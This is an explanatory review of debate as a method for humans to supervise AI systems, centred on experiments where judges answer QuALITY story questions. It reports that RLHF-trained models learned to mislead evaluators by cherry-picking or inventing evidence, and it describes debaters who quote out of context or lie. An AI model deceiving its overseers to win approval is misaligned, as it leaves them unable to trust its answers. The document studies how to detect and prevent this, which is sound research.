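# Can human judges find the right answer to a hard multiple-choice question from a short debate?

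## The judge's task and how the questions are made hard

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two debaters, who may be people or AI models, argue for opposite answers to a question. A judge who could not answer the question alone reads their arguments and picks one of the two answers. If the method works, each debater exposes the other's mistakes, and the judge reaches the right answer without acquiring the debaters' knowledge.

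Since 2022, researchers have tested whether debate helps human judges, mostly using multiple-choice questions about short stories the judges had never read. Arguments didn't help judges who could skim the story under a strict time limit, but judges who saw only the debate and had no time limit did well. Both kinds of experiment took their questions from the same collection, so details of the judge's task probably explain the different results.

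### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), three researchers at OpenAI, proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* as a game between two AI systems. Both systems see the same question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, and a human judge decides who won. The judge might be told, for example, to reward whichever side "said the most useful true thing". One side's win is the other's loss, and each system is trained to win as often as possible.

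Suppose the judge is deciding where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have forgotten about the passport and may never have heard of expedited service, but a debater who gains by mentioning either one will bring it up. They never discuss beaches or average temperatures. If both debaters are strong, the judge can decide from this one line of argument without going through every argument that somebody could have made.

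Irving and colleagues backed this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Let the judge be a program $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question $q$. Alone, $H$ can settle the problems in the class P. If one adviser may hand it a proposed solution to check, it can settle those in NP. With two opposed debaters taking turns, the answer is "yes" exactly when

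$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1,$$

that is, when Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on until $H$ accepts. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this shape cover all of PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

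For example, the judge has little work to do in a debate about how many primes lie below a huge number $x$. Alice states the total and how many of the primes lie below $x/2$. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half and Bob picks again. They repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality.

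All of this assumes perfect players. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, pointed out that the 2018 framework lets the honest side simulate an exponential number of steps, and they designed protocols that need only a polynomial number. Arguments about a story also do not split neatly into halves. Debate about a story depends entirely on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They presented this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting, and it is still an assumption. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined how a developer might argue that a debate-trained research agent is safe. One of the four claims in the outline was that good play in debate implies a mostly honest system.

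In the 2018 game, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie, and the hope is that training ends with two honest debaters. Experiments usually use a cruder setup that assigns one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, partly because human debaters might otherwise both be inclined to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues used this setup in a small test without people. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit. One claimed the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of the pictures.

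The debaters in that test understood digits no better than the judge did, but they could see the picture. Irving and colleagues described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The experiments on story questions make the same substitution by letting the debaters, but not the judge, read the story. In the digit test, the debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not fake any. Irving and colleagues noted that a debate about a coin flip is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

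### Why a wrong verdict does damage

In training, the judge's verdict is the reward, so training strengthens whatever the winning debater did. If judges often pick the wrong answer for a consistent reason, such as a preference for confident prose, the debaters will learn to write confidently. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues proposed training a second model to predict human verdicts and judge most of the debates. That model would copy the judges' weaknesses as well as their good sense.

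This has happened with a single adviser instead of two debaters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method that rewards a model for outputs approved by people or by a model of their ratings. The model chose between two answers to a question about a story and argued for its choice. Evaluators then had three minutes, with access to the story, to decide which answer was right. When the reward imitated earlier human verdicts on such arguments, approval rose by 6 percentage points, but the model's answers became hardly more accurate. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 41.0% of the time before training and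 65.1% after. The trained model had learned tactics such as cherry-picking evidence from the story or inventing it.

Debate is supposed to help because the opponent has an incentive to point out invented evidence. Testing whether the opponent makes a difference requires a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced such a comparison, called consultancy, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge still sees two answers but hears from only one adviser, who argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. They regard consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, since the adviser deliberately misleads the judge in half the sessions. The even split also keeps the comparison with debate fair, because a judge who believes every consultant will be right 50% of the time, the same as a judge who guesses.

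### Sandwiching

Debate is hard to test on a system that knows more than every available person, because nobody can tell whether the judge's verdict was right. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposes a way around this problem called sandwiching. The experimenter chooses a task at which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then looks for a procedure that lets the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of Cotra's examples, people who cannot program try to match software engineers. In another, people who know only one of two languages, perhaps with a dictionary, try to match fluent translators.

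Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) worked out the rules in more detail in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Experts take no part in a trial until the end, when they grade the outcome, because earlier help would spoil the analogy with a future in which no such experts exist. For multiple-choice questions with a reliable answer key, the key can replace the experts. The experimenter then knows the answer and a well-placed person could work it out, but the judge doesn't know it and isn't well placed to find it.

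The judges also have to be people who can't do the task on their own. A comment under Cotra's post suggested two easy ways to arrange this, which were to take people who could do the task and either give them too little time or keep some of the relevant facts from them. Questions about a long story allow both. *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman 2022) treats reading time as expertise, so anyone who spends about 20 minutes with the story becomes an expert on it, and anyone who hasn't can serve as a judge.

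The assumption that a time limit makes the questions hard can fail. Bowman and colleagues gave five people five minutes per question, with the story on the screen and four options to choose from. Without help, four of them averaged 49%, while the fifth scored 89%, apparently through a talent for speed-reading. The researchers dropped the fifth person's results because the design needs participants who lack something that the help could supply. They admitted that this created a selection effect but saw little choice.

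A more basic limit is that a debater who has read the story knows more than the judge but does not reason better. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work and say nobody knows how far success with hidden stories would carry over to a system that can reason better than its judge.

### What the judge gets to see

A judge who sees only two confident arguments can check them only against each other, so choosing between them is close to guessing. The main experiments on human judges of story questions therefore add extracts, which are short quotes from the passage that the debaters select as evidence.

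The judge has to know that the quotations are genuine. Michael and colleagues highlighted certified quotations on the judge's screen. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had software compare each quotation with the passage and mark it as verified or unverified, and told judges to trust only the verified ones. In both experiments the judge never saw the rest of the story. Each debater in the Michael experiment could quote up to 250 characters per round, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. Verification proves that the quoted words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater says they mean or that nothing later in the story contradicts them.

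Other judges got arguments and extracts plus limited time with the passage. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges 90 seconds with all three at once. Clicking an extract scrolled the passage to that spot so the judge could read the surrounding lines. In the follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added counter-arguments and allowed up to five minutes per judgment. Giving judges the passage looks like the most generous arrangement because they can check claims directly, but reading the arguments leaves them less time for the passage. Judges can also get some questions right from the passage and extracts alone, so the experimenters had to use judges with only those materials as the baseline.

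### Building QuALITY

Nearly all of these questions come from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions on long English texts that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) put together at New York University. Its 381 passages are usually described as averaging about 5,000 words. The average is 5,159 tokens, the word-like units that language software counts. Of the passages, 285 are fiction from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction and mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s. The rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction.

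The researchers hired 22 freelance writers, most of them with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. For each passage, two writers each read the whole text and wrote ten questions with four answer options, making 20 questions in total. Writers earned a bonus for each question that patient readers found unambiguous and answered as intended, but that hurried readers mostly got wrong.

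Five annotators answered each question after a hurried reading. They could study the question and its options for as long as they liked before pressing a button to reveal the passage. They then had 40 seconds to skim it or search it for keywords, and 5 more seconds to answer after it disappeared. Pang and colleagues mixed in some easy questions, such as who spoke a given line, to catch people who were not trying. Annotators got 83.8% of those right, compared with 48.2% of the real questions.

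In separate readings with no time limit, three annotators (five for the portions of the set meant for testing models) read the full passage and answered all 20 questions, which took most of an hour. After each question they also said whether it had a single best answer, how much of the passage a reader needed to answer it, and which wrong option was the best distractor. A question stayed in the set if a majority agreed on its answer and a majority found it answerable and unambiguous. Of the 7,620 questions, 6,737 met both conditions.

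The hard subset consists of the surviving questions that at most two of the five hurried annotators answered correctly. It has 3,360 questions, almost exactly half the set.

With only five hurried annotators per question, the label is noisy for any single question. If all the questions had been equally difficult, with each annotator having a 48.2% chance of answering correctly, about 53% of them would have landed in the hard subset by chance. There is evidence that the hard questions are more difficult on average, though. Fresh readers with no time limit did worse on them than on the easy ones. Annotators also said that 81.3% of the hard questions needed at least a long paragraph or two of context, compared with 73.9% of the easy ones, which is a modest gap. "Hard" here means that the answer is hard to find by skimming and searching for 40 seconds. Such a question may not be hard to settle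 once somebody who has read the story points to the right page.

Many of the questions, easy or hard, can't be answered from a single sentence. When Pang and colleagues sorted a sample of 500 by the reasoning required, the largest groups were questions about how best to describe a person or situation, why something happened, or how to interpret something. A typical question is how a character named Meredith feels about the rest of the crew.

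### From four options to two

A debate has two sides, so the experimenters keep only two of the four options: the correct answer and one wrong answer, called the distractor. This raises the chance level, the accuracy expected from guessing, from 25% to 50%. Hurried readers in Bowman and colleagues' study scored 49% with four options, which was well above chance, but the same score with two options would be no better than guessing.

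A judge could answer without reading anything if the distractor were absurd, so the choice of distractor matters a great deal. Michael and colleagues used the wrong option that the untimed annotators most often named as the best distractor, and Khan and colleagues also used the best distractor. The annotators agreed only weakly on which distractor was best, with a median Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement at chance.

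For the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues worked from a draft of QuALITY and used a different rule. They kept a question only if it had a wrong option that at least three of the five hurried annotators had picked, or that more than half of the full readers had named the best distractor. This left an average of 13.3 of the 20 questions per passage. A question could qualify through the full readers' votes even if every hurried annotator had answered it correctly, so this pool may well include questions from outside the hard subset.

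Michael and colleagues, by contrast, used only hard questions, as did Khan and colleagues. Both kept only those that every untimed annotator had answered correctly. Khan and colleagues also required that those annotators found the answer unambiguous. Michael and colleagues dropped questions that needed only a sentence or two of context, because a single extract might be enough to answer them. These selection rules don't suggest that the judges who got no help from arguments had harder questions than the other judges, and if anything they suggest that their questions were easier.

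### The ceiling

Even a judge who had read the story would not score 100%, because some questions are arguable and some of the official answers are wrong. The ceiling is the accuracy of people who read the whole passage without a time limit. Pang and colleagues estimated it on 367 questions, with three new readers per question. The majority vote matched the official answer on 93.5% of questions overall, 97.0% of the easy ones and 89.1% of the hard ones. A single careful reader would probably do slightly worse.

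The 89% figure is presumably too low for the filtered sets, which leave out every question that tripped an untimed annotator. Khan and colleagues treat it as a lower bound for that reason. Michael and colleagues made a new estimate from their debaters, who had read the stories. After each debate the debaters rated the official answer on a scale from 5 (definitely correct) through 3 (totally ambiguous) to 1 (definitely incorrect). They gave a 3 in 10% of cases, a 2 in 1% and a 1 in 2%. Counting each 3 as an even chance of being right, and each 2 or 1 as a loss, gives

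$$1 - 0.5 \times 0.10 - 0.01 - 0.02 = 0.92.$$

The published estimate is about 92.5%, and rounding in the three shares would account for the missing half point. The calculation concerns the quality of the answer key, and it assumes a reader who never slips. The real ceiling could also be higher, as Michael and colleagues note, because people can sometimes guess which answer the question writer had in mind even when they think it mistaken. (Khan and colleagues also report a 92.5%, but that is the score of a language model that judged with the full text in front of it. The match is a coincidence.)

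### Why the stories are fiction

A judge might already know the answer to a QuALITY question about when the Hanseatic League began. General knowledge would not help with a question about the plot of a story, such as why Howell does not want Linton to approach Snead in the restaurant. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues used only the Project Gutenberg stories, so that judges would have to rely on the debate.

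The judges' starting estimates suggest that this mostly worked. Michael and colleagues asked judges before the first argument how likely each answer was to be right, and in 91% of debates the estimates were between 45% and 55%. But the wording of the options still gives some clues. Pang and colleagues' best language model trained on only the questions and options got 43.3% right, compared with 25% for guessing. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the question and two answers were right 60% of the time. So the debate doesn't account for all of a judge's accuracy above 50%. Public-domain stories are also a problem for AI judges, which may have seen the text in training, but not for people who have never read it.

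When the questions are about fiction, judges start without prejudices as well as without knowledge. Irving and colleagues worried that a judge who already believes something false might keep believing it no matter how well the other side argues. Questions about an invented character's motives cannot test this, because judges start at 50%.

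## A sample question with arguments for both answers

Parrish and colleagues published a question about the story *Spaceman on a Spree* (Reynolds 1963), together with the arguments that judges saw in their single-turn experiment. The story's hero, Si Pond, is the only trained space pilot in the world. He retires at thirty after six trips, and his employers give him a banquet and a gold watch. To celebrate, he goes to Manhattan and orders a drink in the Kudos Room, a hotel bar known for attracting celebrities, where a woman named Natalie recognises him.

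The question is what clearly showed Si's humbleness. The right answer is that he didn't realise he would count as a celebrity in the Kudos Room. The wrong answer is his "quaint behavior" at the banquet where he received the watch. A different debater argued for each answer, and neither replied to the other.

### The case for the Kudos Room

The debater for the right answer made three claims and attached an extract to each. The first was that Si feels humble because he is sitting in a place meant for the top of society. The second was that he is taken aback when Natalie recognises him, and that he plays down his achievements. The third was that her beauty impresses him as much as his fame impresses her.

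In the extract quoted for the claim about feeling humble, Si reflects that he used to dream of this sort of thing in his cramped spacecraft, and he finds the drink up to his highest expectations. This shows that he is enjoying himself, but a man who thought he had earned a treat would enjoy himself too. The next lines of the story, which the debater didn't quote, are better evidence. Si looks around for celebrities and is disappointed to recognise none. It apparently doesn't occur to him that he might be one, which is nearly the right answer.

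The extract about the recognition is the most relevant to the question. Natalie's voice changes, she asks whether Si is wearing a space pin, and Si, "disconcerted by the sudden reversal", says yes. But the reversal is in her manner, since a moment earlier she had looked at him coldly and told the bartender that she thought the place was exclusive. She hasn't yet worked out who he is, and Si doesn't play anything down in this extract. He does so about twenty lines later, when Natalie calls him a veteran of six runs to the planets and he answers "modestly" that two of them were only to the Moon. A judge could have found this in seconds by searching the passage for "modest", though not by searching for "humble", which doesn't appear.

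In the last extract, Natalie marvels at meeting Seymour Pond, and Si thinks he has never seen such a beautiful woman in person. The extract shows that she treats him as a celebrity, which must be true for the right answer to hold. It gives little evidence of humility, since a vain man could also stare at a beautiful woman. Si is "gratified" by her attention, which if anything suggests he isn't humble.

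### The case for the banquet

The debater for the distractor argued that people in Si's profession expect a high standard of living and value symbols of prestige, such as the watch. The debater said Si doesn't care for such symbols, prefers practical things, and wants only enough money for the necessities.

The extracts seem to support much of this. In one, Si's employers doubt he has enough shares to live on decently, but he "didn't have their standards". (In the story, dividends from shares called Basic provide everybody's income.) In another, he decides that retiring on a small income is better than making two or three more trips in the hope of a larger one. In the extract about the watch, he would have preferred "something a bit more tangible". A judge who reads all three will see a man with simple tastes, and may well call him humble.

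However, the distractor is about how Si behaved at the banquet, and the argument doesn't mention the banquet or anything he did there. Its only connection to the distractor is the watch. The debater argued for a related claim, that Si doesn't care about prestige, and left the judge to infer the distractor from it.

The nearby claim is also wrong, but a judge can't tell from the debater's extracts. The quotation about a more tangible reward stops at a comma, and the sentence continues "such as a few shares of Variable Basic to add to his portfolio", so Si wanted money. The debater could have included the rest of the sentence within the 250-character limit for an extract. Si refuses further trips because he dreads "space cafard", a madness brought on by confinement and monotony, and he already owns twice as many shares as most people. Before going out, he carefully attaches his space pin to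 his lapel, reflecting that "a bit of prestige didn't hurt you". He then takes the most luxurious hotel suite he has ever seen.

Si is "grinning inwardly" during his "halting little talk" at the banquet because his employers can no longer make him fly, so his halting delivery is poor evidence of humility. He later tells Natalie that the occasion bored him. Reynolds uses the word "quaintness" to describe the watch, which winds itself from the wearer's movements, and never to describe Si. The gold watch, the quaintness and the banquet all appear in the first two paragraphs of the story, so a judge who searches for these words will find them at once, but finding them shows only that the question writer borrowed them.

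The space pin is also evidence against the right answer, because if Si wore it to gain some prestige, he must have had some idea that people would notice him. A debater who used the pin to refute the claim about prestige would therefore have weakened the case for the Kudos Room. Even a reader with the whole text would have to compare the bar, where Si says at least one modest thing, with the banquet, where he privately gloats.

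"The whole text" here means the passage that QuALITY uses, which is shorter than the published story. Pang and colleagues shortened about 40% of the Project Gutenberg texts. In the copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets, the passage breaks off while Si and Natalie are still talking in the bar. In the missing part, Natalie turns out to be an agent hired to ruin Si so that he will have to fly again. The debater for the right answer described her as star-struck, which is a fair reading of the passage but false in the full story. The answer doesn't change, because Si doesn't know she is pretending.

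### Checking a quotation and checking an inference

All six extracts about Si are genuine, which a judge can confirm by clicking them. Checking an inference takes more work, because the judge must decide whether the extract, read in context, supports the debater's claim, and then whether that claim, if true, supports the answer.

How long this takes depends on where the missing information is. A judge can find out what Si wanted instead of a watch by reading the rest of the sentence, and why he is disconcerted by reading a few lines above the extract. Clicking the extract leads to the right place in both cases. But the scene that refutes the claim about prestige comes roughly 2,000 words after the sentence about the watch, and none of that debater's extracts leads there. One of the opposing debater's extracts shows that Si is wearing a space pin, but not why he put it on.

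A judge doesn't need to read any of the story to notice that having simple tastes is different from behaving humbly at a banquet. Rereading the answer option is enough to see that the argument is about something else. This check is easy, but a judge who is busy deciding whether Si really has simple tastes may not think of it.

### The alien ship

Parrish and colleagues chose the example in the paper on their two-turn experiment at random, so it was not picked for being unusually good or bad. It comes from *The Snare* (Smith 1956), in which four people exploring the Moon enter an alien ship that shuts its door and carries them towards its makers' planet. A machine controls the ship and talks to them.

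The question asks for the ship's main concern. In both options, it is to deliver the passengers unharmed, but the recipients are the ship's masters in the right answer and bounty hunters pursuing the passengers in the distractor. Evidence that the ship wants them unharmed therefore can't help the judge choose.

Both debaters nevertheless quoted the same line as their first piece of evidence. In it, the machine asks Kane, a passenger who has been beating his fists against a wall, to stop because its masters will be displeased if he arrives damaged. The debater for the right answer added that the machine turns back to the Moon once Kane threatens to kill everyone, and that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The debater for the distractor pointed out that "masters" is plural and argued that Kane hints at bounty hunters, who would typically want their captives unharmed. As evidence of the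 hint, this debater quoted an extract in which Kane repeats the machine's line and asks, "What does that indicate to you?"

The extract ends with Kane's question. In the story he goes on to answer it himself, and his answer doesn't involve bounty hunters. He expects his threat to work because he has concluded that the ship's makers gave the machine a conscience so that it would always do its best. As with Si's watch, the quotation is accurate but stops just before the words that would have undermined the argument.

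In the second turn, a writer replied to each argument. In the reply for the distractor, the writer accused the other side of hiding the masters' ill intent and claimed that the masters had set a trap for these particular people. One extract was Kane's remark "The end of the line", which he makes when he reaches the blank wall at the end of a corridor. The other was his phrase "like rabbits in a snare", which does describe a trap, but Kane explains in the same speech that the aliens left the ship thousands of years ago for whoever eventually reached the Moon.

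The reply for the right answer repeated that the story has no bounty hunters and quoted the machine saying that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". This is probably the most useful extract in the exchange because it states what the masters want. But the judge has to trust the machine, and can't check whether anything contradicts it without reading the rest of the story.

In the same reply, the writer also carelessly claimed that nobody refers to the passengers as captives. The word "captives" never appears, but only a few lines after the words the writer quoted from him, Kane complains that they will be "prisoners". A judge who clicked on the extract to check it could have ended up trusting the honest side less.

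### Proving that something is absent

The choice between the two options depends on whether the masters are bounty hunters. If the story said so, one extract could prove it, but proving that the story never says so requires the whole text.

A judge with the passage on screen can search for "bounty" and learn within seconds that the word doesn't appear. But the side defending the distractor never claimed that it did; it cited "context clues" instead. To rule out bounty hunters described in other words, the judge would have to read the story or trust somebody who has read it.

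The judge can also learn from evidence the other side fails to produce. In the two-turn experiment, a writer whose counter-argument defended a wrong answer earned $0.75 for each judge who didn't choose the right one, while a writer who defended the right answer earned $0.20 for each judge who chose it. If the story had a line about bounty hunters, a writer paid this way would very likely have quoted it. Instead, the judge got a remark about a corridor. With only one adviser, the judge could have inferred much less from the absence of such a quote.

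But this reasoning depends on the debaters having searched well, and they sometimes miss things. The debater for the Kudos Room overlooked the line in which Si speaks "modestly", so a judge who concluded from the debater's silence that no such line existed would have been wrong.

A judge could also choose between the answers without any extracts. If the masters were bounty hunters, then delivering the passengers to bounty hunters would also be delivering them to the masters. The right answer would still be true, so the distractor can't be more probable. But people taking a reading test may instead prefer the more specific option. In a survey after the pilot, several judges said they had chosen the option with more detailed answers.

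Parrish and colleagues also reread four randomly chosen passages and examined the writers' arguments. On some questions one answer was plainly false, and the writers defending it sometimes took facts out of context or lied. The alien-ship question seems to be of this kind. Other questions asked for an interpretation, and the arguments for their two answers were more evenly matched. The question about Si's humbleness fits better in this group. The researchers rated each argument out of 10 according to whether they could think of a better one for the same answer. First arguments averaged 7.5 for right answers and 7.2 for wrong ones, and counter-arguments averaged 7.9 and 7.1. Writers on both sides apparently made fairly good use of the material in the stories, so better writing alone would probably not have made the wrong answers easy to reject.

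### How much a judge can read

In the single-turn experiment, each debater could write up to 500 characters and attach up to three extracts of up to 250 characters each. For two debaters this comes to

$$2 \times 500 + 6 \times 250 = 2{,}500 \text{ characters}.$$

An English word takes up about six characters, counting the space after it, so 2,500 characters is about 420 words. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) estimates that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, based on 190 studies with 18,573 participants. At that speed, 420 words take about 105 seconds, but the judges were given 90 seconds for those words and the story.

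Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words per minute, so they would need between 83 and 143 seconds to read the full allowance. Many debaters used less than the allowance, attaching an average of 2.4 extracts to each argument. But the Si Pond example isn't far below the maximum. Its two arguments and six extracts contain about 360 words, which an average reader would need about 90 seconds to read once. Parrish and colleagues had set the character limits partly so that judges could finish the arguments in time. An average judge could just about do so here, but would have no time left to follow up an extract or think about the answer.

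In 90 seconds, a judge could read only a small part of the story itself. Brysbaert's average reading speed for fiction is somewhat higher, at 260 words per minute, because fiction uses shorter words. At that speed, a 5,000-word story takes about 19 minutes, and a judge would read 390 words, or 8% of it, in 90 seconds. Brysbaert also cites an older estimate of 650 words per minute for people scanning a text for particular words, which would get a judge through about a fifth of the story. A keyword search covers all of it, but only for words that the judge thinks to look for.

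Most judges didn't use the full 90 seconds. Judges who had the arguments, the extracts and the passage took a median of 57 seconds, which is enough to read about 225 words. Judges who had the extracts and the passage but no arguments took a median of 54 seconds, only 3 seconds less. An average reader would need about 40 seconds to read the two arguments about Si. If those arguments are typical, judges must have skimmed the arguments, skipped them or spent less time on the rest.

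The two-turn experiment gave judges more time. In its pilot, judges first worked without a time limit and without the passage. The better-performing half took a median of 73 seconds over the first round of material and another 56 seconds over the second. These times are a little shorter than calculated, partly because some judges saw extracts without arguments. The main experiment then allowed five minutes per judgment. After spending 105 seconds on a full set of first arguments and extracts, a judge would have more than three minutes left, enough to read about 850 words of the story. That is plenty for reading the lines around every extract, but only about a sixth of an average passage.

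## How judge accuracy is measured

The simplest measure of a judge is the share of verdicts that match the answer key. Suppose judges who read a debate about a story are right 72% of the time. Guessing would give them 50%, and people who had read the whole story might reach 90%, so the judges' score is a little over halfway between the two. That doesn't show that the debate helped, because judges who skimmed the story for the same length of time, with no arguments to read, might also have scored 72%. If they would have scored 77%, the arguments did harm.

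### What each comparison isolates

In the single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues gave every judge the same 90 seconds but varied the material, showing the passage alone, the passage with extracts, or the passage with extracts and arguments. If judges are more accurate with extracts than with the passage alone, the gain comes from the evidence in the extracts and from knowing where in the story to look. The third condition adds only the arguments, so comparing it with the second measures how much the arguments help, minus whatever judges lose by spending time on them. Comparing the third condition with the first would also include the benefit of the extracts.

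The extracts are not a neutral baseline, because the debaters picked them to support their arguments, half of which were for wrong answers. A judge who sees only the passage and extracts already has evidence selected by two well-informed opponents. If judges do no better when they also read the arguments, that counts against the written arguments, but not against having opponents choose the evidence.

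When judges never see the passage, their accuracy has to be compared with other baselines. One is the accuracy of naive judges, who see only the question and the two answers. The gain over naive judges measures the effect of everything a debate supplies, including extracts from the passage. Another baseline is consultancy, in which a single consultant argues without an opponent. Comparing debate with consultancy isolates the effect of having an opponent, provided judges read the same amount in both. Michael and colleagues therefore let a consultant write up to 1,500 characters per round, compared with 750 for each debater, and Khan and colleagues also doubled the consultant's word limit.

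Khan and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two. They had assigned the answers at random, so a judge could meet more of one kind than the other. A judge who believed everybody and got 12 honest consultants out of 20 would have a raw accuracy of 60%, but the average would correctly be 50%.

### The share of the gap recovered

Khan and colleagues also report how much of the distance between a naive judge and an expert reader a method covers. They took the formula from Burns and colleagues (2023), who studied how well weak models can supervise strong ones:

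$$\text{share of gap recovered} = \frac{\text{protocol} - \text{naive}}{\text{expert} - \text{naive}}.$$

They applied it only to AI judges, but it works equally well for their human judges, who scored 88% with debate and 60% without any help. For the expert figure they had the 89% that Pang and colleagues measured on the hard questions. This gives

$$\frac{88-60}{89-60} = \frac{28}{29} \approx 97\%.$$

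If expert readers could get every question right, debate would close 28/40, or 70%, of the gap. With the 92.5% ceiling that Michael and colleagues estimated for a similar selection of questions, it would close 86%. The verdicts are the same in all three cases, so the same experiment can support both "debate closes almost the whole gap" and "debate closes about two thirds of the gap."

A ceiling of 89% is too low for these filtered questions, as Khan and colleagues' own results also suggest. When they pooled verdicts from up to six judges per question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy with debate rose to between 95% and 98%. If the ceiling were 89%, those judges would have recovered more than 120% of the gap without reading the story.

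The naive figure is also uncertain, since it comes from 480 verdicts on a separate set of 24 questions, but this uncertainty matters less. If naive judges' true accuracy were 50%, the share recovered with a 100% ceiling would rise only from 70% to 76%.

### Votes of three judges

In the single-turn experiment three judges answered each question in each condition, and Parrish and colleagues reported how often at least two of them were right and how often all three were. These figures aren't comparable with the accuracy of individual judges. If each judge is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

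$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p).$$

For $p = 0.7$, this is $0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$. Taking the majority vote therefore raises accuracy from 70% to 78.4% without making any individual judge more accurate. All three judges would be right only 34.3% of the time.

Treating judges as independent is a strong assumption when they read the same misleading extract. Suppose each judge is right 90% of the time on easy questions, which make up two thirds of the total, and 30% of the time on misleading questions, which make up the rest. Each judge's average accuracy is 70%. A majority vote of three corrects most of the scattered mistakes, raising accuracy on the easy questions to 97.2%, but it reinforces the shared ones, lowering accuracy on the misleading questions to 21.6%. Overall accuracy is then 72%.

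Khan and colleagues found that pooling judges' verdicts on the same question improved accuracy considerably. Many of the judges' errors must therefore have been scattered. They tried a plain majority, the most confident single verdict, and votes weighted by confidence or by its square, and the two weighted votes worked best. They couldn't tell how much of the gain came from cancelling out judges' mistakes or weak performances by the honest debater, because judges of the same question did not all read the same debate.

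### Inattentive judges and missing answers

Parrish and colleagues paid single-turn judges $0.15 per task and $0.40 more for a right answer. A careful judge who is right 65% of the time earns $0.41 for about 90 seconds of work. A judge who guesses earns $0.35 on average and could finish in ten seconds. The bonus rewards accuracy on each task, but a guesser would earn far more per hour, so the researchers needed a way to identify guessers.

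About 10% of the tasks were catch trials, which look like ordinary questions but have easy answers. In the passage-only condition, a judge could find the answer with a keyword search. In the other conditions, the researchers attached material from a different question to the wrong answer, so that anybody who read it would notice the mismatch. They barred judges who scored below 60% after at least five catch trials in a condition. A judge who guessed had an even chance of passing after five trials, but the researchers kept checking as the trials accumulated. They eventually barred 6.2% of workers, and the median accuracy on catch trials was 88.9%.

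Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of check in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each participant read one AI-written debate or consultancy about a scientific or technical subject, then answered a question about an uncontroversial detail in it, chosen so that it would not favour either side. The researchers recruited about 690 people and kept 507, dropping those who failed the check or finished suspiciously fast, and a few others at random to balance the groups. Excluding inattentive participants makes the data cleaner, but it means the results describe people who read debates attentively, not everyone who might be hired to judge them.

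Selecting judges by skill has a similar effect. For the main two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues kept the 16 most accurate of 32 pilot judges. Khan and colleagues reduced 30 judges to 21 based on how well the judges agreed with one another and explained their verdicts, deliberately without using the answer key.

Some judges give no answer. In the single-turn experiment, the material disappeared after 90 seconds and the judge had 30 more seconds to choose. If the judge still hadn't chosen, the software submitted a blank, which Parrish and colleagues marked wrong. A random guess would have had a 50% chance of being right. If 5% of judges timed out in one condition and none in another, this rule would lower measured accuracy in the first condition by 2.5 percentage points compared with forcing a guess. The condition with the most to read is the most likely to be affected.

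Abstentions in the two-turn experiment raise the same problem on a larger scale. When judges had the passage and extracts and only a weak incentive to abstain, their first verdicts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.1%, and they abstained 8% of the time. With a stronger incentive, the figures were 63.3%, 13.7% and 23%. Accuracy therefore fell by 11.5 points if abstentions count as errors, but rose slightly, from 81.4% to 82.2%, if they are left out. Parrish and colleagues left them out of their main analysis, and noted that the incentive would have had a significant effect if they had counted abstentions as errors.

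### Paying judges to admit doubt

A flat bonus for right answers gives a judge no reason to report uncertainty. In the two-turn experiment, the bonus instead depended on where the judge set a seven-point slider, which had "abstain" in the middle and three degrees of confidence on either side. Parrish and colleagues started with a bonus schedule they called "simple" and later changed to one that encouraged abstaining.

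| Slider position | Simple: if right / if wrong | Pays best when the chance of being right is | Encourage abstaining: if right / if wrong | Pays best when the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | +$0.15 either way | below 57.1% | +$0.20 either way | below 71.2% |
| Slightly confident | +$0.30 / −$0.05 | 57.1–62.5% | +$0.35 / −$0.17 | 71.2–76.2% |
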